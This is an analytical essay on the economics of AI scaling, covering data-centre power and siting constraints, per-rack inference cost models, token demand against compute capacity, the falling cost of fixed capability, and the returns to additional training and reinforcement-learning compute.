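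xAI chose a more expensive option in Memphis. When its Colossus data centre opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from a Washington think tank, says xAI rented generators that trucks can haul, which cost far more to run per unit of power than a large gas plant. The delay calculation explains why that could be a sensible choice.

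On-site gas power limits how much the owner of a well-connected site can charge, as oil does in the Norwegian example. If on-site power costs $150 per megawatt-hour and grid power costs $80, a developer would pay at most $70 per megawatt-hour extra for a site with grid power. For a 1.1 GW site, that is $675 million a year, about 9% of the cost of running it. But this limit applies only if the developer can get gas equipment quickly. If turbines take four years to arrive, the owner of a site that is ready now can also charge the developer for avoiding the wait.

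The shortage of turbines and transformers is probably temporary. As with chips and memory, manufacturers can shorten lead times by building more factories, whereas the number of rivers is fixed. Money may not be the main obstacle either. At an assumed $2,500 per kilowatt, a gas plant for a 1.1 GW data centre would cost $2.8 billion, or 8% of New Carlisle's capital cost.

Nuclear power is the slowest and most expensive option. The two reactors that came online at Plant Vogtle in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 took about ten years to build and cost more than $30 billion for about 2.2 GW. At that price, enough nuclear capacity for New Carlisle would cost at least $15 billion. A developer might accept that cost for a plant that could run for 60 years, but it would not help get chips running by 2030.

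### Is power a smaller obstacle than it seems?

Epoch AI thinks the United States will probably generate enough electricity for AI. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* lists a December 2025 article with the summary "Why power is less of a bottleneck than you think." Ostrovsky makes a similar case, starting with the low cost of energy relative to hardware. US generation has barely grown for decades, but demand hasn't grown much either, so flat output doesn't show that the country can't build more.

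Others accept most of this but argue that the problem is how long it takes to get power. CSIS says large cloud companies can't get enough electricity even for the chips they already have, and that developers care far more about how soon they can get power than about its price. Fortune (2025) reported a Goldman Sachs warning that the grid could severely limit the industry's growth, and contrasted this with China, where visitors found that AI companies took power for granted. Works in Progress agrees with Epoch AI that the United States has enough energy, but calls the connection process the main bottleneck.

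So far, the growth of the largest sites supports Epoch AI's view. Companies brought 1 GW sites online despite five-year queues, partly by generating their own power. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation. By August 2026, Fermi America had chosen a company to build a 2.6 GW gas plant for its Texas campus, according to Data Center World. North American tenants took up a record 25 GW of data centre space in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier.

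However, successful sites don't show how much more companies would have built without the delays. Some of the servers that were unsold in November 2026 couldn't be installed because data centres were late. Demand for power could also become much larger, with Ostrovsky estimating that US AI data centres could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue. All of US industry used 120 GW on average in 2025. AI alone would then use nearly all of the 76 GW that peak-time cuts might free, even if every data centre took part. Further growth would depend on new power plants and power lines, which take longer to build.

 

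According to Epoch AI, US grid connection requests for 200 MW or more have taken over 55 months, so a small developer that needs 50 MW can use sites that a leader looking for 2 GW cannot. Securing power is one of the few things that get harder as a firm itself grows, which gives smaller rivals some protection.

### Splitting a training run

The leader can reduce that disadvantage by dividing its training among several sites. The largest US power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW, so no single plant could supply a 10 GW run. Epoch AI's plan for a run of that size over 23 sites relies on gas plants with 300 to 800 MW each to spare. The largest of these gas plants, Rock Springs in Maryland, produces 2% of what it could in a year because it runs only when local demand peaks.

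Google has already trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data centre buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft, Google and others are now linking gigawatt-scale sites, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Linked sites could split a 10 GW training run into ten blocks of 1 GW.

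Utilities may prefer smaller sites too. If an AI company goes bankrupt, a utility can find new customers for 300 MW more easily than for 5 GW, and it will have spent less on new power lines. But splitting a training run across sites doesn't reduce the total power needed. If five developers each want 10 GW, they still need 50 GW in total.

### Local consent

Residents can block a data centre even where there is plenty of power. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count that Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Measures usually reach the ballot where people already object, so these places aren't a random sample.

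Opponents of data centers cite air pollution, water use and electricity bills. In Memphis, levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can worsen lung disease, spiked near Colossus after xAI installed its gas turbines. Generating power from gas on site can therefore solve the problem of connecting to the grid while making consent harder to get.

The evidence on whether data centres raise electricity bills is mixed. Ostrovsky reports that states with many data centres, such as Virginia and Iowa, often had smaller price increases than the national average between 2020 and 2025. A data centre can lower other customers' bills by sharing the cost of existing power lines, or raise them if the utility has to build new lines and those customers pay for them. In early 2026, wholesale electricity prices in the region served by the grid operator PJM were 76% higher than a year before, and an independent monitor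 attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres.

Developers can try to buy consent. One per cent of New Carlisle's capital cost would be $350 million, or $10,000 for each person in a town of 35,000. That is less than a year's delay would cost. But each town can ask for at least what the last one received, and money may not persuade people who worry about their health.

By mid-2026, opposition had not reduced the number of plans. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals above 100 MW worldwide in six months. North America's share of the planned power fell from 80% in 2025 to 64%, while the share of Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% to 21%. Some developers may be leaving places where power or consent is hard to get, though the shift could have other causes, such as government support abroad.

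### Site data that would show rising costs

The best test would follow one developer's sites in the order it built them. For each site, it would record how much land, grid connection and on-site generation cost per megawatt, the price of electricity, and the time from the first request for power to full operation. It should exclude chips, which cost so much that they would hide changes in the other costs. It should compare sites of similar size in the same region, because a 2 GW campus is harder to connect than a 200 MW one anywhere.

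If each new site took longer and cost more than the last, even after turbine makers had expanded, good sites would be running out in Ricardo's sense. If costs rose for a few years and then fell as new factories and power lines opened, the shortage would be temporary.

Another test is the difference in price between a plot with an approved grid connection and a similar plot without one. This difference is close to a pure rent, so a lasting increase would be good evidence of scarcity. Works in Progress proposes that power plants bid for faster connection studies. If data centres did the same, their bids would directly show how much getting connected a year earlier is worth to them.

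## How the cost of using AI changes as use grows

Using AI can get cheaper even as memory, servers and grid connections get more expensive, because developers keep finding ways to get more answers from each chip. On a single rack of chips, each extra user lowers the average cost of an answer until the rack is fully busy. Across the industry, though, extra users can cause a shortage if demand grows faster than companies can install racks. Over several years, better models and chips have greatly reduced the cost of reaching a given test score.

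### Sharing one rack

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Each request has 8,000 tokens of input, such as a question and some documents, and gets a 1,000-token answer.

The rack first processes the whole input at once, which is mostly arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and for each token it must move the model's parameters, about 500 gigabytes, from memory to the processors. The memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so this takes 0.87 milliseconds per token, or 868 milliseconds for the whole answer. Each transfer can be used to write the next token for every user in the batch, so 500 users need no more transfers than one user would.

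Other work grows with the number of users. The rack stores each conversation's intermediate results in a KV cache so it doesn't have to reprocess the input for every new token. Reading one user's cache over the whole answer adds about 0.5 milliseconds. Each user also needs about 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic, 1 for the input and 0.5 for the answer.

A provider can overlap the two kinds of work by processing new inputs while the memory is busy with other users' answers. The time for a batch of B users is then the larger of these two numbers:

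moving data = 869 + 0.5B milliseconds

arithmetic = 1.5B milliseconds

They are equal at about 870 users. The costs in the table are based on an assumed rent of $5 an hour for each chip, or 10 cents a second for the rack.

| Users at once | Time for the batch (milliseconds) | Output tokens a second | Cost per million output tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 870 | 1,150 | $87 |
| 10 | 874 | 11,400 | $8.74 |
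| 100 | 919 | 109,000 | $0.92 |
| 400 | 1,069 | 374,000 | $0.27 |
| 870 | 1,305 | 667,000 | $0.15 |
| 2,000 | 3,000 | 667,000 | $0.15 |

Beyond 870 users, the processors have no spare capacity, so extra users only make everyone wait longer. To keep answers fast, the provider needs a second rack. If the second rack costs the same as the first, the cost per token is the same with two full racks as with one. In this model, growing use raises the cost per token only if the next rack is more expensive to rent, power or connect.

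Large providers therefore pay less per token than very small ones, but this advantage disappears at a fairly small scale. A provider with only 400 users on its rack pays 78% more per token than one with 870, but a provider with a hundred full racks pays no less than a provider with one. A full rack handles about 667 requests a second, or 40,000 a minute.

These figures are idealised. Epoch AI compared a more detailed version of the model with 111 test runs on real chips. The model matched the tests best with processors at 65% of their advertised speed, memory at 30%, and an extra delay of 5 milliseconds per step. These adjustments lowered the estimated output of a rack from a little over 600,000 tokens a second to 400,000, which would raise the lowest cost in the table to $0.25. The lower estimate is still an extrapolation, because the largest test used far fewer than 72 chips.

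The turning point of 870 users is also uncertain. A fixed delay at each step raises the number of users a rack needs to reach its lowest cost. Speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together, lowers that number because it gives the processors more work per user. The first rows of the table probably overstate the cost, since Kimi uses only 32 billion of its parameters for each token and a rack with few users doesn't have to load all the parameters.

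### Why long inputs cost more

An AI agent working on a large program may need to read far more than 8,000 tokens. The model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of an input roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. It also doubles the KV cache, and the rack has to read the cache for every token it writes. With 25,000 tokens of input, the processors are fully busy at 130 users instead of 870.

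Epoch AI applied the calibrated model to all the GB200 and newer GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The last column assumes that the shortest requests cost $0.25 per million output tokens.

| Input tokens per 1,000-token answer | World output, tokens a second | Approximate cost per million output tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 | 20 billion | $0.25 |
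| 25,000 | 6 billion | $0.80 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | $10 |

Increasing the input from 8,000 to 25,000 tokens raises the cost of an answer roughly in proportion to the length. Increasing it from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens makes the input 16 times as long and the answer 40 times as expensive. This increase comes from longer requests, so it would affect a provider with one customer as much as a provider with millions.

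Providers can avoid some of this cost by reusing the KV cache. Agents often resend the same long text with a little added at the end each time, and a provider that has kept the cache doesn't have to process everything again. Epoch AI modelled each request separately, so its figures leave out this saving. But the caches take up a lot of memory. SemiAnalysis noted in August 2026 that long conversations strain the high-bandwidth memory on AI chips, which forces providers to move some caches to ordinary memory or storage drives.

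The cost of long inputs also depends on the model's design. A September 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* measured how long users wait for the first token of an answer. For two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the wait grew with the square of the input length, so an input ten times as long could take a hundred times as long. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, the wait grew almost in proportion to the input length. Waiting time is only a rough guide to cost, but the difference suggests that developers can do a lot to limit the cost of long inputs.

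### Token demand and inference capacity

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, in line with total computing power. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can move data, was growing 4.1-fold. In the short run, capacity to process long inputs could grow at closer to that rate, because memory bandwidth limits such requests more.

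Demand seemed to be growing much faster. Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, about ten times as many as a year earlier. The newsletter Exponential View estimated that all providers processed 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second, and this total had also been growing about tenfold a year. Epoch AI concluded that a "compute crunch" was probably near, especially for agents with long inputs.

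The two growth rates are hard to compare. Providers served all of these tokens, so if capacity at a fixed model size grows 3.4-fold and output grows tenfold, the remaining factor of 2.9 has to come from smaller models, better software, or chips that were previously idle or used for other work. Many providers also cut their prices over the period, which encouraged people to use more. If prices and model sizes had stayed fixed, demand would probably have grown less than tenfold.

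The token counts don't show that the chips were full either, because they very likely include input tokens. If eight of every nine tokens are input, 5 billion tokens a second include about 560 million output tokens, or 3% of the 20 billion that the newest chips could produce from short requests. If there are 128 input tokens for each output token, the output would be about 8% of capacity for long requests.

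Providers could still run short of compute. They use much of it for research and training, and demand peaks when people are awake. Some models also take more chip time than Kimi. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi, and Epoch AI guesses that it is considerably larger.

Potential demand is larger still. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, which Epoch AI converts to about 1 million output tokens per employee each day. Apple reportedly allowed some engineers to spend up to $300 a day on AI, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi. About 14 million software engineers worldwide use AI daily. If they all used it at between these two rates, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. The newest chips could supply even the upper figure with medium-length inputs, but only an eighth of it with the longest inputs.

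The upper figure assumes that all these engineers spend the full $300 a day. At 250 working days a year, that would cost their employers about $1 trillion, so the figure is better evidence of how much engineers could use than of how much employers would soon buy.

Capacity for agent work has grown faster, at 4.6-fold a year according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026). If demand starts at a tenth of capacity and grows tenfold a year, it catches up in 2.1 years with capacity growing 3.4-fold a year, and in 3.0 years with it growing 4.6-fold. The faster growth would therefore delay a shortage by about a year, but wouldn't prevent one unless demand slows or users switch to models that need less compute.

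Switching models can greatly change how many AI agents the same memory can run. An October report listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions on efficient open models. The low end of the frontier range is about one agent for each of the world's 30 million software engineers.

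### Usage limits and peak hours

When demand exceeds capacity, a company can raise its prices or limit how much each customer gets. In the spring of 2026, AI developers mostly chose limits. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that by late March, some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's Claude were reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that they would use up their limits faster during peak hours. It also stopped some outside tools, including the agent program OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions, and it had lowered a default setting for how the model thinks.

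OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while its coding assistant, Codex, grew to 4 million weekly developers. Closing a video service frees chips for other work, but Scientific American doesn't give this as OpenAI's reason.

Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher whom the magazine interviewed, says flat-rate plans cause trouble because someone who uses AI ten times as much costs roughly ten times as much to serve. A heavy user of an email service, by contrast, costs the company little more than a light user. Suppose ten subscribers each pay $20 a month for AI, and light users cost $5 to serve while heavy users cost $50. With nine light users and one heavy user, the company takes in $200 and spends $95. If agents turn four of the light users into heavy users, it spends $275 and loses $75.

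Peak-hour limits make sense because chips cost almost as much when idle as when busy. If a rack could produce tokens for $0.15 per million when always full, but is full only eight hours a day and idle the rest, its tokens cost about $0.45 per million. An extra request at night uses a rack the provider has already paid for, while one at the busiest hour either displaces another customer or requires another rack. A provider can also fill quiet hours with research, although training already runs around the clock and takes some of that time.

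According to Heim, AI companies would rather limit usage than raise prices because limits let everyone keep using the product. Providers can also send easy questions to a cheaper model, as ChatGPT's automatic mode does. These measures can raise the true price without changing the advertised one, so price lists don't show the full effect of a shortage. For example, a subscriber who still pays $20 but can do only half as much work pays twice as much for each task.

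Heim expects prices to rise eventually. Epoch AI also expects tokens from the largest models to become more expensive. It expects ordinary users to move to smaller models, while the largest are used for valuable work such as programming. It thinks these users may not get worse answers, because smaller models are improving quickly.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill over the last three years. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science at 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well at 0.04 cents a question.

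The cost fell 7- to 10-fold a year for game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics. It fell fastest soon after a model first reached a given score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate had slowed to 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up and the technology improves.

Earlier estimates vary widely. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. It has since said that this work is not ideal evidence, partly because the work didn't count how many tokens reasoning models use. *The Price of Progress* (November 2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, also tracked this price and found that it fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

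Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, gets a much smaller estimate with a different method. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices, estimated each model's capability from its scores on many benchmarks, and used a regression to estimate how much the price of a token changed at constant capability between January 2025 and July 2026.

| What stays the same | Price or cost | Fall in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
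| The model | Posted price per token | 7% |
| Capability | Posted price per token, across models on sale | 40% (95% interval 10% to 59%) |
| A fairly high minimum capability | Lowest posted price per token | 57% |
| Benchmark score | Lowest cost of reaching it, 2025 estimate | 80% to 90% (5- to 10-fold) |
| Benchmark score | Lowest cost of reaching it, 2026 estimate | 92% (13-fold) |

The first two rows differ because companies rarely cut the price of an old model and instead release a better one at a similar price. A customer who never switches models therefore gets very little of the saving. About half of the fall in Zhu's main index happened in just two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data.

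The lower rows follow the cheapest option, and the cheapest seller can cut prices much faster than the average one. The last two rows also measure the cost of a whole answer, which depends on how many tokens the model uses. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with only 5 million. The total cost fell about threefold while the number of tokens fell almost ninefold, so each token must have nearly tripled in price. An index of token prices would record that increase but miss the fall in the cost of reaching the same score.

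Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task but could not establish that it had fallen. This doesn't contradict the 13-fold estimate. Zhu had token counts from only one date, in July or August 2026, and applied them to earlier months. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in the Epoch AI study.

A more serious doubt about benchmarks in general is that test questions may leak into the training data, so a small, cheap model can score well without being as capable as the expensive model it appears to match. Zhu found signs of this in six of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it reduced the estimated yearly price fall from 59% to 32% in the version that treats capability estimates as exact. A similar problem could affect the 13-fold estimate, but the size of the effect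 is unknown.

Subsidies may also explain some of the fall in prices, since AI companies can sell below cost while investors cover the losses. But a company that cuts its gross margin from 50% to zero only halves its price, and selling at a tenth of cost would lower it another tenfold, for a total of 20-fold. A price that falls 13-fold a year falls about 2,200-fold in three years, so subsidies are unlikely to explain most of the decline.

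Better hardware explains only a small part of the 13-fold yearly fall in the price of using AI. Chip performance per dollar rises 49% a year, which leaves an almost ninefold yearly fall to be explained by smaller models, shorter answers, better software, fuller racks and thinner margins. A rise in memory or chip prices can therefore slow the decline without reversing it. For example, a 45% increase in the cost of computing would reduce the 13-fold fall to a 9-fold one.

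Prices in Zhu's main index stopped falling for a while. They rose by about 5% between January and July 2026, though the uncertainty interval runs from a 17% fall to a 32% rise. Chip rents were rising and developers were limiting usage in some of those months, so a shortage may have been the cause. The lack of an important new cheap model would have the same effect.

### Do harder tasks keep AI expensive?

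The philosopher Toby Ord argues that recent progress depends on spending more each time someone uses a model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out his reasoning and replies to it. Ord starts from the claim that reinforcement learning mostly helps models by letting them make good use of longer outputs. A model may work through thousands of intermediate steps, call other programs and check the results. Customers get the benefit only if they pay for the extra tokens.

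When most of the cost of AI comes from running the model, a large developer gains less from spreading its training costs over more customers. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training and each hard task costs $500 to run. With 1 million tasks, the average cost is $1,500 per task. With 100 million tasks, the training cost per task drops from $1,000 to $10, which brings the average down to $510, but no number of additional tasks can bring it below $500.

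Ord also thinks that reinforcement learning gives poor returns. OpenAI published two charts of its o1 model's scores on a mathematics competition. Using 100 times as much compute for inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the improvement. At that rate, matching the improvement from inference would take 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. Ord found that later OpenAI models were broadly consistent with this.

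Epoch AI replies that the charts can't support a precise estimate because they have too few points and no numbers on the compute axis. The result is very sensitive to the slopes. Using 60 and 33 percentage points instead of "half" reduces 10,000 to about 4,300. Epoch AI also cites experiments in which a better training method more than doubled the slope, although at a much smaller scale. If the slope increased that much here, reinforcement learning would give at least as much improvement per hundredfold increase in compute as inference does.

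Epoch AI largely accepts that new, harder tasks are expensive to run at first, but argues that the cost then falls. Developers can train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, teach models to reason more briefly, and run them on better chips with better software. If rebuilding the web interface of a complex economic model cost $50,000 when an AI system could first do it, a tenfold yearly fall would bring the cost to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At the 13-fold rate in the later study, the cost would be about $300 after two years.

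The cost of agent work may fall by less than the 13-fold estimate suggests. Very small models may never handle a wide range of this work, however well developers train them, and heavily distilled models seem to fail more often outside the tests. The five benchmarks behind the estimate cover mathematics, science and games, so they are weaker evidence about long software projects, where Ord's argument matters most. A better test would repeat a fixed set of long agent tasks every few months and record the lowest cost of a correct result, including failed attempts and the time people spend checking.

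Ord and Epoch AI are partly describing different customers. Suppose that each year the hardest useful task AI can do requires ten times as much work, while the cost of a given amount of work falls tenfold. A customer who repeats the same task pays a tenth of the previous year's price, while one who always wants the hardest task pays the same amount each year. The cost burden Ord describes persists for the second customer because a new expensive task replaces each one that becomes cheap. Whether this discourages use depends partly on what people would charge for the same work. For example, $500 is expensive for a software task done by a chatbot, but cheap compared with a week of an engineer's time.

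### Why bills keep rising

A customer's bill is the cost of each task multiplied by the number of tasks. Suppose a company pays $1 each to summarise 1,000 reports. A year later, a summary costs 10 cents, so the company summarises 5,000 reports for $500. It also pays $20 each for an agent to fix 100 software faults that no model could fix the year before. The bill has grown from $1,000 to $2,500, even though a summary costs a tenth of what it did.

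If the price of a token at constant capability falls 40% in a year and customers use ten times as many tokens, they spend six times as much. Customers also tend to switch to better models when these come out. In Zhu's data, the average posted price of the models on sale rose about 7% a year while the price at constant capability fell. At that average price, using ten times as many tokens after a year would cost almost eleven times as much, though the average gives every listing equal weight and many customers use the cheaper ones.

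Much of the growth seems to come from people using AI more heavily. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily AI use more than doubled. If the number of regular users doubles while token use rises tenfold, each user accounts for about five times as many tokens. Agents make such an increase easy because one request from a person can set off hundreds of requests between programs.

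Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, use grows eightfold in a quarter, while the cost of a fixed capability falls by about half. If the researchers kept doing the same kinds of tasks at the lowest available cost, they would be doing about 15 times as many by the end of the quarter. More likely, they also gave the agents longer and harder work. Their use can't keep doubling every month for long, because it would grow 4,096-fold in a year.

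## Whether each extra dollar still buys as much capability and revenue

The price of a fixed capability has fallen quickly, but developers also spend heavily to build more capable models. Whether that spending still pays off depends on the measure of return. A new model can make fewer prediction errors, score higher on tests, finish more work or bring in more revenue, and one of these can improve without the others.

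### Orion and what followed

In late 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in May to expect a significantly better model, according to the report, which is quoted in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*.

*Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* collects similar accounts from anonymous employees at Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's Orion had matched GPT-4 after a quarter of its training, but improved less than the company hoped during the rest. Good new text was hard to find, and the synthetic data OpenAI tried made Orion too similar to the company's older models. Altman replied, "There is no wall." Anthropic's Dario Amodei saw no sign of progress levelling off, but said it could stop at any time.

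OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reports that two former employees said the company had originally meant it to be GPT-5. GPT-4.5 cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o, the company's standard model. It was clearly better than GPT-4o at general knowledge, but many early users found it worse at mathematics and programming than reasoning models already on sale.

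None of these reports gave Orion's loss or its training compute, so they can't show whether it fell short of the scaling laws. Outside experts estimate that GPT-4 has up to 1.8 trillion parameters and GPT-4.5 up to 4 or 5 trillion. If the training data grew in proportion, compute rose five- to eightfold. On the curve in *Meek Models*, that increase would remove only about a quarter of the reducible loss, so a modest improvement is roughly what the formula predicts.

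A later comparison also makes Orion (GPT-4.5) look less like a failure. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-4.5 scores 137.6, about two points above the trend that Epoch AI fits to the best models without reasoning, although GPT-4.5 is one of the ten models used to fit that trend. GPT-4.5 kept up with earlier progress, but reasoning was already producing better results. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had reached 142.7 two months earlier.

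Developers then put more effort into reasoning but kept pursuing larger training runs. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits one of its 2026 models to large investments in both pre-training (the initial training on text) and reinforcement learning.

### Steady points from growing budgets

The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, while the best models without reasoning had gained 6 points a year. Capability improved faster even though the computing power of newly sold chips grew more slowly than in 2023, which suggests that the new methods raised the return on compute, at least for a time. The comparison is rough because leading developers were taking a larger share of the chips and reasoning models use more compute for each answer.

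In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*. The earlier trend implied about 168 by then, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174. The record is at the top of that range, so it may be an early sign of faster progress or just an unusually good model.

Returns can fall even when gains are steady, if each gain costs much more than the last. If a developer's yearly spending rises from $10 billion to $30 billion and then to $90 billion, while its best model gains 14 points each year, the first 14 points cost an extra $20 billion and the next 14 an extra $60 billion. Each added dollar buys a third as many points as it did the year before.

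That calculation treats every point as equally valuable, but the index can't show that they are. Its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a point is a twentieth of the difference between those two models. If a model's usefulness doubled every seven points, it would quadruple each year in the example, rising from 1 to 4 to 16. Each added dollar would then buy a third more usefulness in the second year than in the first. The same scores and budgets are therefore consistent with either falling or rising returns, depending on how much usefulness each point adds.

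### A test with a maximum score

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) uses scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, to argue that scaling alone will bring little further improvement. The paper fits an S-shaped curve that reaches 90% at 10^25 operations and levels off near 95%. Ten times as much compute adds about 12 percentage points at 10^25 operations, about 3 at 10^26, and less than 1 beyond 10^27.

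Scores on any exam must flatten as models approach the maximum, so this pattern would appear even if the models kept improving in other ways. Shukla also anchors the curve to only two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, and assumes an S-shape. Shukla reports that other types of curve gave similar results at high compute, but the ones named in the paper also level off, so their agreement adds little support for the fit.

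The steepness of the curve is a further problem. Shukla takes an exponent of 0.34 from research by Hoffmann and colleagues and applies it to compute. In their formula, 0.34 describes how loss falls as the number of parameters grows, and the exponent for data is 0.28. A developer has to divide compute between the two, so when it does this in the best way, the exponent for compute is

(0.34 × 0.28) / (0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.154

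This is almost the same as the figure in *Meek Models*. Ten times as much compute removes 54% of the reducible loss with an exponent of 0.34, but only 30% with an exponent of 0.154. A curve based on the larger exponent approaches the ceiling too quickly.

A small gain near the top of an exam can also be a large improvement. Shukla calculates that going from 90% to 95% takes more than five times as much compute and asks what the last few points are worth. Those points halve the number of wrong answers, which may matter a great deal to someone who needs many correct answers in a row.

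### From test answers to finished projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring paid work. It tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, and human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. An agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good as the professional's.

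| Date | Best agent | Success rate | Projects, approximately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The first three rates come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, though The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5. Anthropic published the last one in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Better models account for only part of the increase, because the July results also used stronger scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of its work) and Fable 5.2 ran at a high effort setting. The index also doesn't subtract the cost of running the agent, so it measures work done rather than work done per dollar.

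Still, a 16-fold rise in about a year looks very different from exam scores that are levelling off, partly because small differences in error rates add up over a long project. The table gives the chance of success when one uncorrected mistake ruins the work.

| Mistakes per step | One-step question | 100-step project | 1,000-step project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 96% | 2% | Almost 0% |
| 2% | 98% | 13% | Almost 0% |
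| 1% | 99% | 37% | Almost 0% |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.25% | 99.75% | 78% | 8% |

Cutting the error rate per step from 4% to 1% raises the success rate by three percentage points on short questions and 35 points on 100-step projects. Further improvement matters less for those projects and more for longer ones. The Remote Labor Index is also capped at 100%, so scores will rise more slowly as agents approach that limit, even if they are only beginning to manage harder work.

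If a typical project on the index took 100 steps, raising the success rate from 2.5% to 41.3% would require the mistake rate per step to fall about fourfold, from 3.6% to 0.9%. Cutting the reducible loss fourfold takes roughly 10,000 times as much compute on the *Meek Models* curve, but training compute grows only about four- or fivefold a year. So if mistakes fall in proportion to loss, larger training runs alone can't explain the higher success rate. Most of the improvement would have to come from reinforcement learning, better scaffolding, more compute for each answer, or better training data.

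Real agents can check their work and fix mistakes, so a mistake doesn't always ruin the project. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that leading systems were still bad at recovering from basic errors in long workflows. An agent that learns to recover can finish much longer projects even if it makes just as many mistakes, but a test made up of separate questions would barely show the improvement. They also found that agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before.

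Some of the gains also save time. OpenAI reports that in simulations of OSWorld 2.0, a test of using computer programs, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Finishing a task faster doesn't necessarily make it cheaper, because the newer model may use more expensive computing each minute.

### Returns to reinforcement learning

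Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, for which developers have less experience in predicting returns. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) studying how a model's success rate on new problems changes with training compute. They fitted this formula:

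success rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

Here C is the compute used so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how sharply the curve rises. For example, a model might start at a 20% success rate and have a ceiling of 60%, with M at 10,000 GPU-hours and B at 1. Its success rate would be about 24% after 1,000 GPU-hours, 40% after 10,000, 56% after 100,000 and just under 60% after a million. The first two tenfold increases in compute add about 16 points each, and the last adds about 3.

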